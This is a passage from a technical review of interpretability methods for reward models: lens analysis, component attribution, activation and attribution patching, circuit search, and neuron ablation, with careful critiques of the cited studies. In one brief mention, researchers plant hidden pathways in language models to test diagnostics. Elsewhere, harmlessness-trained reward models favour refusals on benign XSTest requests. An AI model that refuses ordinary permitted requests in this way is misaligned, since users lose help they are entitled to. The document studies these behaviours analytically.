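| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, half of the difference along the reward direction appears only at around the 29th of 32 layers, whatever the type of pair. According to Nadaf, this is consistent with a single preference mechanism that forms near the model's output. ArmoRM reaches the halfway point at earlier layers, and the layer varies much more between pairs, which Nadaf attributes to ArmoRM's multi-objective design.

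ArmoRM's depths may only reflect the size of the final difference. The two increase in the same order, from correctness (depth 0.64, difference 0.02) through verbosity and helpfulness to safety (depth 0.78, difference 0.10). When the final difference is close to zero, a small fluctuation in an early layer is enough to reach half of it, so pairs with weak margins will tend to crystallise early and at erratic depths. Projecting onto an average direction that the model never uses would make this worse. With only four rows, the match could be a coincidence. Repeating the analysis with w(x) on pairs with similar margins would help to test this explanation.

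Nadaf also compared the two models' lens curves on one representative pair for each of three preference types and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. Any two curves that stay low for most of the network and rise near the end will correlate, so these figures are only weak evidence that the models are similar.

Component attribution gives similar results to the lens. For each pair, Nadaf ranked the components by the absolute size of their contribution and counted how often each one made the top ten. A random ranking would put each of the 65 components in the top ten for about 31 of 200 pairs. In Skywork, the last MLP appeared in 198 or 199, and the one before it in 195 to 197. In one helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs contributed 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points. In ArmoRM, the last MLP appeared in 192 to 196 of 200 pairs, but the components below it varied more. For safety, the second most frequent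 component was the MLP at layer 12, much earlier in the network, which appeared in 139 pairs.

Late MLPs have an advantage in such a ranking because no later layer can cancel or transform their output before it reaches the reward layer. If the last MLP also adds unusually large vectors on any text, it would rank highly along almost any direction. Repeating the count with random directions in place of $w_r$ would show how much of its dominance is related to preference.

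The same doubt applies to the overlap between preference types. Nadaf listed the ten most important components for each type and computed the Jaccard overlap of each pair of lists (the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one). Skywork's overlaps ranged from 0.82 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.88, so any two of its lists shared nine or ten components. ArmoRM's ranged from 0.43 to 0.67, with means of 0.50 to 0.58 depending on the type, so any two of its lists shared six to eight. Two random lists of ten would typically share one or two.

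Nadaf's evidence does not establish the conclusion that Skywork uses the same circuit for every type of preference and ArmoRM uses more specialised ones. A list of the largest contributors is not a circuit, and preference types that share the last few MLPs could still depend on quite different computation earlier on. For example, a head that detects unsafe requests and a head that checks facts could both feed the same late MLP without either appearing on a list.

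### Concept directions

Projection onto $w_r$ also works for directions that don't belong to any one component, including the sparse autoencoder features covered in a later section. Nadaf built directions for six concepts: agreement, verbosity, helpfulness, formality, confidence and hedging. For each concept, the library takes pairs of answers, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't, averages the differences between their vectors, and rescales the result to a vector v of length 1. The cosine between v and $w_r$ ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

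Nadaf then ran what the paper presents as a causal test. It adds αv to the stream at the last token, for six values of α between −2 and 2, and records how the reward changes. The slope is the change in reward per unit of α. For Skywork, the results were:

| Concept | Cosine with $w_r$ | Slope | Slope ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
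| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, hardly varies. The layer at which the library adds the vector explains why. By default it is the final layer, where nothing remains but the normalisation and the reward output. If σ stays roughly constant, adding αv there changes the reward by

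$$\Delta r \approx \frac{\alpha \, w_r \cdot v}{\sigma} = \alpha \, \frac{\lVert w_r \rVert}{\sigma} \cos(w_r, v)$$

The slope is then the cosine multiplied by a number that is the same for every concept, here about 2.9, so measuring it adds no information beyond the cosine. Any vector, including a random one, would give a nearly straight response curve when added just before a linear output. The straightness is therefore not strong evidence that the model represents each concept as a linear direction, although Nadaf treats it as such. A real causal test would add the vector in an early or middle layer, where later layers can respond to it.

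For ArmoRM, the cosines were between −0.05 and 0.08, and the slopes were below 0.01 in size. The ratio of slope to cosine varied from about 0.05 to 0.10, as expected if the cosine comes from the average of the 19 directions while the slope comes from the model's real score. ArmoRM's low cosines therefore don't show that its reward is unrelated to these concepts.

The Skywork cosines are not trivial, since two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, far below 0.25. It is less clear what they represent, because confidence and hedging are near opposites but have almost the same positive cosine. Perhaps the answers that show a concept are also longer, more fluent or more elaborate than those that don't, and all six directions share that component. In Nadaf's behavioural tests, Skywork gave lower rewards to longer answers and to more confident ones, despite the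 positive slopes for verbosity and confidence. This adds to the doubt about what the cosines represent, but the evidence is very weak because each test used only two or three pairs.

### Which kinds of preference the final vector represents

A single reward can't show whether the model distinguishes a harmful answer from an incoherent one, since both may score low. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, looked for such distinctions in the final vector, before $w_r$ reduces it to a number. Their benchmark, MRMBench, has six tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each task, they froze the reward model and trained a linear classifier on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers to predict a label, such as "harmful" or "harmless", from the final vector. They then tested the classifier on about 1,000 more answers.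 A harder version of the benchmark has three classes instead of two.

On the easier version, the best of the 8-billion-parameter models, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for a baseline built on the same language model. According to the paper, the baselines are reward models trained on open preference data, so the gap doesn't measure how much of this information was in the language model before any reward training.

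Wang, Huo and colleagues conclude that no reward model does well on all six dimensions. The harmlessness scores separate the models, ranging from 54.5% to 90.9%. Some of the other scores look suspicious, because five of the 16 models score exactly 90.9% on complexity and several unrelated models have near-identical scores on verbosity and coherence. A classifier that always gives the most common label would produce this pattern. If that happened here, a complexity score of 90.9% reflects the mix of labels in the test set more than the reward model itself, and comparisons across dimensions are unreliable.

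The benchmark does seem to relate to how well reward models perform in use. The researchers trained ten reward models from two base models, using 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, and then trained a policy with each one. For every dimension, the correlation between the classifier's accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. More data probably improves both, so the correlation doesn't show that representing a dimension well improves the policy.

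A classifier can succeed with information that does not affect the reward, so these tests show what the model represents, not what it rewards. The paper tries to close this gap with "inference-time probing", which groups the final vectors of labelled answers into clusters for each dimension, then measures how far a new answer's vector is from the centre of each cluster. A short distance to a harmlessness cluster is supposed to mean that the reward relies on harmlessness. The distances had some practical value as a warning signal. When the researchers discarded training samples far from every cluster, the policy's win rate was 62.5%, against about 57% with ordinary training and 54% when they discarded the same number at random. But the distance does not depend on $w_r$. In the two-layer example, moving a final vector in the direction (1, 2) would change its distance from every cluster without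 changing $w_r \cdot h_{final}$.

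## Swapping activations between the chosen and the rejected answer

Component attribution measures what each component writes along the reward direction, but not how the reward would change if the component behaved differently. Measuring that requires an intervention such as activation patching. The researcher runs the model on one answer from a preference pair while replacing one component's output with the output it had on the other answer.

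### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the steps for ordinary language models. They need little change for a reward model:

1. Run the model on the prompt with the rejected answer, and store every component's output at every token.
2. Run it on the prompt with the chosen answer and record the reward.
3. Run the chosen answer again, but replace the output of the component under test with the stored one. All later layers recompute from the altered stream.
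4. Divide the drop in reward by the original margin.
5. Repeat for every other component.

For a component c, the result is

$$\text{effect}(c) = \frac{r_{chosen} - r_{chosen}[c \leftarrow rejected]}{r_{chosen} - r_{rejected}}$$

Suppose the chosen and rejected answers have rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, and swapping one attention head lowers the chosen answer's reward to 1.1. The effect is the drop divided by the original margin, or 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. An effect of 1 means that the swap removes the whole preference, and an effect above 1 means that the chosen answer now scores below the rejected answer's original reward. A negative effect means that the component had been lowering the chosen answer's reward. The effects of different components need not add up to 1, because two components on the same path can each have an effect of 1. The ratio becomes unstable when the two rewards are nearly equal,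 so over many pairs it is safer to average the drops and the margins separately and then divide.

### Necessary, sufficient or simply removed

The steps above describe noising, in which activations from the rejected answer go into the run on the chosen one. Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the preference. In denoising, the researcher puts one activation from the chosen answer into the run on the rejected answer and measures how much of the margin comes back, which tests whether that component is sufficient.

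Noising and denoising can give very different results. Suppose a late MLP adds a bonus to the reward only if one head signals that the answer is on topic and another signals that it is correct. The chosen answer triggers both heads and the rejected answer triggers neither. Noising either head removes the bonus, so both look necessary. Denoising either head alone has no effect, because the other signal is still missing. If either signal were enough for the bonus, noising one head would have no effect, because the other would still trigger it, while denoising either one would restore the whole preference. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with AND and OR gates, and recommend considering such structures when choosing between noising and denoising.

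Real networks contain partial OR gates. When researchers disable a component, others sometimes partly make up for the loss, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. Noising would then show only about 30% of the component's normal contribution, which is often still enough to notice.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros and needs no rejected answer. Unlike noising, it also picks up components that add equally to both answers. Nadaf, whose library offers all three modes, suggests using zero ablation only when there is no contrasting answer.

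Noising can make a component of a reward model look necessary for the preference when the swap has only garbled the network's representation of the answer, since garbling will probably lower the reward. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of similar false positives in language models, where a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement. Denoising is less prone to this error because garbling the representation of a rejected answer is less likely to raise its reward.

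### A component that attribution misses

A small invented network shows why patching can disagree with component attribution. It has one early head and one late MLP, no normalisation, and $w_r = (2, -1)$. At the last token, the head writes (1, 2) for the chosen answer and (0, 0) for the rejected one. The MLP has a single neuron, which computes

$$n = \max(0,\; 0.4 h_1 + 0.8 h_2 - 1)$$

from the stream $(h_1, h_2)$ and then writes n × (1, 0.5). Everything else in the stream is zero.

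The head's output is at a right angle to $w_r$, since 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so its attribution is zero. For the chosen answer, the neuron's value is 0.4 + 1.6 − 1 = 1, and the MLP adds 1.5 to the reward. For the rejected answer, the neuron stays at zero. The margin is 1.5, and attribution assigns all of it to the MLP. But noising the head turns the neuron off, which removes the whole margin, as noising the MLP also does.

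| Component | Attribution | Noising: true drop | Noising: gradient estimate | Denoising: true rise | Denoising: gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early head | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Late MLP | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In this network, attribution is wrong about the head but right about the MLP, because nothing comes after the MLP except the reward output.

### Estimating the swaps from a gradient

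Patching needs a separate run for every component. According to Nadaf, patching all 64 attention and MLP sublayers of Skywork for a single pair takes about 30 minutes on an A100 GPU, compared with about 10 seconds for component attribution. Patching 200 pairs would therefore take about 100 hours, and testing individual neurons would be infeasible.

Attribution patching approximates the same swaps. It treats the reward as a linear function of each component's output a, so the estimated change is the difference in activation multiplied by the gradient:

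$$\Delta r \approx (a_{rejected} - a_{chosen}) \cdot \frac{\partial r}{\partial a}\bigg|_{chosen}$$

Attribution patching is easily confused with component attribution because of its name. Component attribution multiplies the activation difference by the fixed vector $w_r$. Attribution patching uses the gradient, which also includes the response of the later layers, so it can detect the early head in the toy network. *AtP* (2024) reports that the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair, whatever the number of components. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) states that for n pairs and k components, the number of passes grows with n instead of with n times k.

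*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) showed that the method extends to connections between components with the same amount of compute. A later component's input is a sum of earlier outputs. To score one connection, the researcher multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input. A single backward pass computes the gradients needed for every connection.

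Gradient estimates can be far off. In the toy network, the gradient of the reward with respect to the head's output is (2.6, 0.2) in the chosen run: (2, −1) from the direct path along $w_r$ and (0.6, 1.2) through the neuron. Multiplying it by the change of (−1, −2) predicts a drop of 3.0, twice the true one, because the neuron reaches zero halfway through the change and then stops falling. In the rejected run, the neuron is already off, so the gradient is just $w_r$. This is at a right angle to the head's change of (1, 2), so the estimated effect is zero. *SAGE* (2024) describes this problem of zero gradients and the usual remedy, integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. Here the neuron is active for half of the path, so the average gives the correct 1.5.

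*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured such errors on language models of up to 9 billion parameters. For each task, it averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. With Llama-3.1-8B, the error was about 20% on two tasks and 53% on factual recall. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the gradient estimate. The errors came mainly from non-linearity in the layers after the patched component, not in the component itself.

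They proposed a correction that adds a second-order term, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{T}H\delta$, where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one cut the error on one Llama task from 19.8% to 3.5%, but the error on factual recall only fell from 53.2% to 48.7%. Another option is to measure some effects exactly. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched 256 neurons per layer and used the typical error in a sample of them to adjust the estimates for the rest. On Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates exactly.

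Zhang and Wang changed one token or swapped a name, whereas two natural answers differ almost everywhere. Since the leading error term grows with the square of δ, the gradient estimates are probably worse for natural preference pairs. A sensible compromise is to shortlist components with attribution patching and then patch those exactly. The estimate can be zero for an important component, so the researcher should also patch a random sample of the components left off the shortlist.

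### Which token replaces which

Both methods need a rule for matching the tokens of the two answers. The two runs share the same prompt, and later tokens can't influence earlier ones, so their activations are identical until the answers begin and swapping them at prompt tokens changes nothing. A head that identifies what the question asks for could therefore be essential to the preference and still have zero effect at every prompt token. To find it, the researcher would have to keep the answer fixed and vary the prompt, for example by scoring "It is Canberra" as an answer to both "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What is the largest city in Australia?"

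All the measured effects therefore come from answer tokens, which Nadaf's library matches only by position. The activations at the fifth token of one answer replace those at the fifth token of the other, whatever the two tokens are. If the answers differ in length, the library copies activations only over the length that both sequences share.

In the earlier pair, the chosen answer is "It is Canberra." and the rejected one is an 80-word reply about Sydney. Counting end markers, the chosen answer has perhaps five tokens and the rejected one about 100. Noising replaces the activations at the short answer's end marker, where the model outputs the reward, with those from the fifth token of the long reply, somewhere in its first sentence. Denoising replaces activations only at the first five tokens of the long reply, not at its end marker.

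No attention sublayer follows the last MLP, so its output at earlier tokens can't reach the last token. If the copying stops before the last token, patching the last MLP has exactly zero effect, however much it contributes to the margin. The same is true of the last attention sublayer.

| | Chosen answer longer | Rejected answer longer |
|---|---|---|
| Noising the last MLP | Zero by construction | End marker receives a mid-answer activation |
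| Denoising the last MLP | End marker receives a mid-answer activation | Zero by construction |

In the Canberra pair, the last MLP could thus look necessary but not sufficient merely because one answer is longer than the other.

Minimal pairs with equal token counts avoid most of this. For natural pairs, a researcher can patch only the last token, where both answers have the same end marker. That comparison is clean, but it misses whatever a component does in the middle of an answer. (Work on judge models has used position-aware tracing, which a later section covers.)

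### The gap between attribution and patching

Nadaf's main finding is that attribution does not predict patching effects in Skywork or ArmoRM. For the first pair in each of three preference types, he ranked the 64 sublayers by the size of their attribution and of their noising effect, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings (1 if they are identical, −1 if they are reversed).

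| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Each correlation comes from a single pair. The p-value of 0.0002 for Skywork's helpfulness pair covers only the 64 sublayers in that pair, so it doesn't show whether another helpfulness pair would have a similar correlation. ArmoRM's figures are even harder to interpret because its attributions are based on an average direction that the model never uses.

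On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP (mlp_L31) has the largest attribution of any sublayer, at 5.60 points, but the first MLP (mlp_L0) has the largest patching effect, at 30.31 points. Late MLPs have patching effects near zero. On the correctness pair, attention sublayers in the middle of the network have the largest patching effects, at 13 to 16 points.

Nadaf explains the gap by redundancy, arguing that parallel paths compensate for a disabled late MLP, while nothing later in the network can recover what the early layers provide. The part about early layers is plausible, and the toy network shows a simple way for it to happen. But redundancy can't explain a near-zero effect for mlp_L31, because only the normalisation and the reward output come after it, and neither can compensate as a later layer could. If the swap had given mlp_L31 its output from the end of the rejected answer,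 the reward should have changed by about mlp_L31's attribution, apart from the effect of the normalisation.

The library's copying rule suggests a different explanation, though Nadaf did not test it. If the rejected answer in this pair was the shorter one, the swap never reached the last token, so mlp_L31 must have had zero effect. Other late sublayers would then have small effects because few attention sublayers remain to carry their altered outputs to the last token.

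For the early layers, the swap may have scrambled the input. The first MLP receives little besides each token's own embedding and the output of one attention sublayer. After the swap, the stream at "Canberra" might combine the embedding of "Canberra" with an MLP output computed for "the" or a bullet point, and a similar mismatch would occur at almost every answer token. All later layers would then process a sequence that corresponds to no text. The 30-point effect of swapping mlp_L0 fits this account. The final difference for Skywork's helpfulness pairs averaged 6.4 points, so unless this pair was very unusual, the effect was several times the margin, whereas replacing everything in the chosen run with the rejected answer's activations would change the reward by exactly the margin. However, large contributions that normally cancel could also produce an effect of this size, so the evidence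 is not decisive.

Two experiments could separate these explanations. If the copying rule is the cause, the effect of mlp_L31 should rise to roughly its attribution when the paired answers have equal token counts. To test for scrambling, a researcher could take the replacement activations for mlp_L0 from an unrelated answer with about the same reward as the chosen one. If the reward still falls by 30 points, the effect has little to do with the preference.

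Attribution and patching measure different quantities, and Nadaf is right that researchers should not substitute one for the other. But these six correlations are a poor estimate of how much the two methods' results differ, and the negative sign may be an artefact of how the library matches tokens.

### Activations that the network never produces on its own

Interventions can produce activations that don't occur naturally, and scrambled input is an extreme case. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the activation (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, √2 from its centre. Swapping one component while leaving the others alone similarly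 combines parts that may never occur together.

Such a departure can be harmless if it occurs in directions that don't affect the later layers. Grant and colleagues call it "pernicious" if it activates pathways that natural inputs never use. For example, a swap might lower the reward as expected, but through neurons that play no part in scoring real answers. Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim the researcher wants to make.

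Nadaf's library includes a check based on this work. It fits a mean μ and covariance Σ to a component's activations on ordinary answers and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the patched activation a, which measures how unusual the activation is given the normal spread in each direction:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

The library flags activations with D above 2. It labels a flagged swap harmless if the swap changes the reward by less than 10% of the margin, and pernicious otherwise.

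Both thresholds are doubtful. A distance of 2 is fairly unusual in one dimension, but the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. For a well-fitted Gaussian in Skywork's 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary activation has D of about 64, so the check would flag nearly every activation unless the code rescales the distance. The 10% rule then labels every component with a sizeable effect as pernicious, including any that really produce the preference.

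Even a well-calibrated distance may be a poor guide to whether an intervention worked through the model's normal mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models that were inactive on every normal test prompt, so they knew which interventions depended on them. Among interventions that produced the expected answer, they tested how well various distances identified those that had worked through a planted pathway. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.82 in one setting but 0.32 in another (0.5 is chance). Distance to the nearest natural activation did worse than chance on one of the two tasks in every model.

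Looking at the layers after the intervention worked better. This test reruns the patched model with each later neuron held within the range it shows in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. Its AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the test was unreliable in the three larger models.

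In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range, which is reassuring. But those interventions used short, closely matched prompts, and swapping activations at every token between two unrelated answers disturbs the model much more. The test would also need adapting for a reward model, because rewards have no discrete classes. A researcher could instead take the normal ranges from natural answers with similar rewards.

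### From a ranking to a circuit

Each patching effect comes from changing one component while the rest of the network stays intact, so a list of large effects is not yet a circuit. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) summarises the usual procedure for finding one. The researcher first chooses a behaviour and a metric, here the margin on a set of preference pairs, then chooses the units and draws the graph of connections between them. Finally, the researcher removes whatever the behaviour doesn't need, checking the metric after each removal.

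"Removing" a component here means replacing its output in the chosen run with the one from the rejected run. If the researcher replaces everything, including the embeddings, the two rewards are equal and the margin is zero. A candidate circuit C therefore has the faithfulness

$$f(C) = \frac{r_{chosen}[\text{all outside } C \leftarrow rejected] - r_{rejected}}{r_{chosen} - r_{rejected}}$$

This calculation requires answers with the same number of tokens. Khadka's own score compares next-token probabilities, which a reward model does not have.

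The search that takes the least compute keeps the connections with the highest gradient scores. ACDC, another automated method, tests connections one at a time and drops those whose removal barely changes the output. Khadka compared the two on ten behaviours of GPT-2 small, which has about 32,000 connections between its heads and MLPs, and required a faithfulness of at least 0.9. To predict a gendered pronoun, ACDC needed 67 connections and the gradient ranking needed 100. For the name-completion task of Wang and colleagues, ACDC needed 211 and the gradient ranking needed at least 1,000. Finding ACDC's smaller circuits took between about 3,400 and 20,000 forward passes per behaviour, and each pass would take far more compute in a reward model with 8 billion parameters than in GPT-2 small.

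Khadka also trained a policy to do the pruning. Between 30% and 50% of the connections in the policy's circuits had gradient scores too low for inclusion in a score-based circuit of the same size, yet deleting them lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours. This is another reason not to treat the top of a gradient ranking as the circuit. Zhang, Zheng and Wang point out that even precise estimates of individual effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit, because components interact when a researcher changes many at once.

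Two controls help to show that the particular components in a candidate circuit matter. The researcher removes the circuit from the full model, which should eliminate the preference, and compares the circuit with random sets of components of the same size. In Khadka's seven held-out behaviours, faithfulness was between −0.05 and 0.04 after removing the circuit, and 0.00 for random circuits of the same size.

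A circuit can easily outperform a random set of connections, since the random set may contain few unbroken paths from input to output. For a preference circuit, it is fairer to compare it with random components from the same layers, because early layers matter for processing any text. Suppose a circuit of 20 heads keeps 80% of the margin on new pairs. If layer-matched random sets typically keep 10%, the choice of heads clearly matters, but if many of them keep 75%, the search has found little more than which layers the model needs.

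## Neurons for helpfulness, harmlessness and stylistic bias

If a reward model judged helpfulness with one set of neurons and harmlessness with another, developers could inspect or repair each judgement separately. Nadaf studied whole sublayers and found that the top contributors were nearly the same for every type of preference in Skywork but differed more in ArmoRM. Two studies from 2026 looked for single neurons, one for those behind helpfulness and harmlessness and the other for those behind stylistic habits such as favouring long answers.

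### Helpful, harmless and mixed reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova trained reward models on HH-RLHF, which has separate helpfulness and harmlessness subsets. They started from six small language models (three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2), the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained one reward model from each on the helpful pairs, one on the harmless pairs and one on both. With three random seeds, this gave 54 reward models.

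The models with a single objective learned a crude preference for either refusing or complying. RewardBench includes prompts from XSTest, a safety test in which some requests deserve a refusal and others only contain alarming words. The harmless models chose correctly on 98.7% of the requests that deserve a refusal and 5.8% of the others, so they preferred the refusal almost every time. The helpful models showed the opposite pattern, scoring 11.5% and 91.4%. The mixed models scored 86.1% and 63.9%.

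Only the mixed models learned much about when to refuse. If the two kinds of prompt in XSTest count equally, the mixed models average about 75% and the specialists 52%. Tanwar and Atanasova, however, stress that the mixed models often do worse than the specialists, and call this "alignment tension".

### Scoring neurons by their average activation

To find the neurons for an objective, the study averages each neuron's activation over the texts in that objective's dataset:

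$$s_j = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[a_j(x)\right]$$

Here x is a prompt followed by an answer, and $a_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron j. The 10% of neurons with the highest averages count as the neurons for that objective. In all three types of reward model, most of these neurons are in the late layers.

This score does not measure how a neuron's activation differs between the chosen and rejected answers. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 5.0 on both answers, while another has 0.8 on the chosen answer and 0 on the rejected one. The first averages 5.0 and the second 0.4, so the first ranks higher, although only the second contributes directly to the margin. A neuron that is active on any English text could easily be included in the list.

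In an appendix, Tanwar and Atanasova compared activations on chosen and rejected answers. The root mean square difference across neurons was below 0.005 in every model, and they concluded that mostly the same neurons process both answers. But averaging over all neurons can hide a large difference in a few. The helpful reward models based on GPT-2 small, which has 36,864 MLP neurons, had a difference of 0.0013. A single neuron that differed by 0.25 would produce that figure if no other neuron differed.

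### What happens when the neurons are set to zero

Tanwar and Atanasova found that setting the top 10% of neurons to zero lowered the harmless models' accuracy on harmlessness tasks by an average of 12 points and the helpful models' accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points. Accuracy on the opposing objective rose by about 5 points for the helpful models and 1 point for the harmless ones. They conclude that these neurons support their model's objective and inhibit the other.

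The pattern is simpler in individual sets of pairs than in the averages. The table gives accuracy before and after ablation on five of RewardBench's sets. AlpacaEval (easy) pairs a strong answer with a weak one. In LLMBar (neighbour), the worse answer looks appealing but responds to a slightly different request.

| Test | Harmless models: before | after | Helpful models: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
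| Offensive requests, should refuse | 99.0 | 71.6 | 18.7 | 35.1 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 98.7 | 71.2 | 11.5 | 27.5 |
| XSTest, should respond | 5.8 | 32.8 | 91.4 | 70.1 |
| AlpacaEval (easy) | 17.8 | 35.4 | 87.4 | 69.0 |
| LLMBar (neighbour) | 74.3 | 62.3 | 23.5 | 31.1 |

Every figure moved towards 50%, the result expected from guessing. The study reports 17 such sets for each of the two specialists, and 33 of the 34 averages ended closer to 50% than they began. The exception went from 49.4% to 50.9%.

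A model that is right only 6% of the time has a strong preference for the wrong answers, so almost any damage to that preference will raise its accuracy. The gains on the opposing objective therefore don't show that the neurons were inhibiting it. Ablation may just have made the rewards less informative, as the study's own analysis also suggests, since rewards for both preferred and rejected answers shrank towards zero. The 12-point average also combines large changes in opposite directions, because the harmless models lost 22 to 30 points on six tasks and gained 25 and 27 on the two that reward answering.

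Ablating random neurons had less effect than ablating the chosen ones, so the chosen neurons matter more than average. But the control is weak, because zeroing a neuron with a high average activation disturbs the network more than zeroing one that is usually near zero. The random neurons should have come from the same layers and had similar activations. The effect also varied greatly between models. On harmlessness tasks, SmolLM2-1.7B lost 24 points, GPT-2 small lost 1.5, and GPT-2 large hardly changed.

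### Neurons on both lists

The Jaccard overlap between the helpful and harmless neuron lists was about 50% for each starting model, so each list shares about two-thirds of its neurons with the other. Random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%.

That control accounts for the concentration in late layers, but not for the fact that both reward models started from the same language model. A neuron with a high average activation before reward training will probably have one afterwards. Ranking the original model's neurons on unrelated text would show how much of the overlap existed before reward training.

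Tanwar and Atanasova then ablated three groups of neurons in the mixed models. Removing the shared neurons lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. The drops were 1.2 and 0.8 points, respectively, for neurons found only on the harmless list, and 0.0 and 0.8 for those found only on the helpful list. If the original lists are the same length, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it.

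In the last experiment, they patched activations between models instead of between answers. This works because all three reward models share a starting point, so a given neuron is in the same place in each. They copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model, first from the helpful model and then from the harmless one, and checked whether the two patches moved the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction (+1) or opposite directions (−1).

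On harmlessness tasks the average score was −0.50, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. A score of −0.50 means the two patches disagreed in three-quarters of cases, assuming every patch had some effect. On helpfulness tasks the average was −0.039, so the patches agreed about as often as they disagreed. The score doesn't reflect the size of a change, so a shift of a tenth of a point counts as much as one of 20 points.

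Tanwar and Atanasova take this as evidence that the two objectives compete for the same neurons and that this lowers the mixed models' accuracy. The harmlessness result shows that the shared neurons carry different information in the two specialists. But one specialist nearly always favours refusing and the other nearly always favours complying, so important neurons from each would be expected to pull a model that does some of both in opposite directions. Whether sharing these neurons lowers the mixed models' accuracy is a separate question, which a researcher could test by training mixed models in a way that discourages the overlap and seeing whether accuracy improves.

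These are also weak reward models by current standards. Their average accuracy ranged from 64% to 75% on held-out pairs of the kind they were trained on. An 8-billion-parameter model has more neurons and might separate the objectives better, but nobody has repeated the experiment at that size.

### Holding the style neurons still

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) measured five text features that a program can count: length in characters, paragraph breaks, the share of the answer's words that also occur in the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For 500 RewardBench examples, they computed the rank correlation between each feature and each neuron's activation at the last token. They then fixed the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations at their median values whenever the reward model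 scored an answer.

In this section, "neuron" also includes the entries of attention's query vectors, which it did not in the sections above. By this definition, the two reward models, GRM (2 billion parameters) and FsfairX (about 8 billion), have roughly 1.2 million and 2.2 million neurons. The researchers tuned the number of neurons for each feature on the same 500 examples and fixed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and 0.085% in FsfairX.

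Their reasoning comes from causal mediation analysis. An answer x affects the reward partly through the selected neurons, whose activations are m(x), and partly through the rest of the network. An ordinary margin includes both routes:

$$\text{total effect} = r(x_1, m(x_1)) - r(x_2, m(x_2))$$

Fixing the neurons at the same values m* for both answers closes the first route and leaves the controlled direct effect:

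$$\text{controlled direct effect} = r(x_1, m^*) - r(x_2, m^*)$$

In the Canberra example, the short correct answer beat the long wrong one by only 0.5 points, because the long answer gained 1.5 points from its length. If the selected neurons carried exactly the effect of length, fixing them would raise the margin from 0.5 to 2.0, the effect of correctness alone.

Neurons that correlate with length may also carry other information. If longer answers in the 500 examples tend to be better, a neuron that tracks quality will correlate with length. Fixing the selected neurons would give a margin of 1.0 if they also carried half of the correctness effect, and the reward model would lose some of its ability to recognise the right answer. Length can also influence the reward through neurons that weren't selected, so some of the bias may remain. The controlled direct effect excludes whatever passes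 through the selected neurons, which may include more than the bias or only part of it.

Most of the neurons with the strongest correlations are in early layers, except those for word overlap in FsfairX. This study ranked neurons by correlation, while Tanwar and Atanasova ranked them by average activation in different models. Either measure may favour certain layers regardless of the preference, so the two results together don't show that reward models process style early and values late.

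### Comparison with a plain length penalty

Shinoda and colleagues compared their method with a much simpler fix that subtracts 0.001 points from the reward for every character in the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent. The correct answer has the better style in RM-Bench's easy pairs, and the wrong answer has it in the hard pairs.

| Test | GRM: original | neurons fixed | length penalty | FsfairX: original | neurons fixed | length penalty |
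|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, all | 88.96 | 89.13 | 89.13 | 86.68 | 86.80 | 89.67 |
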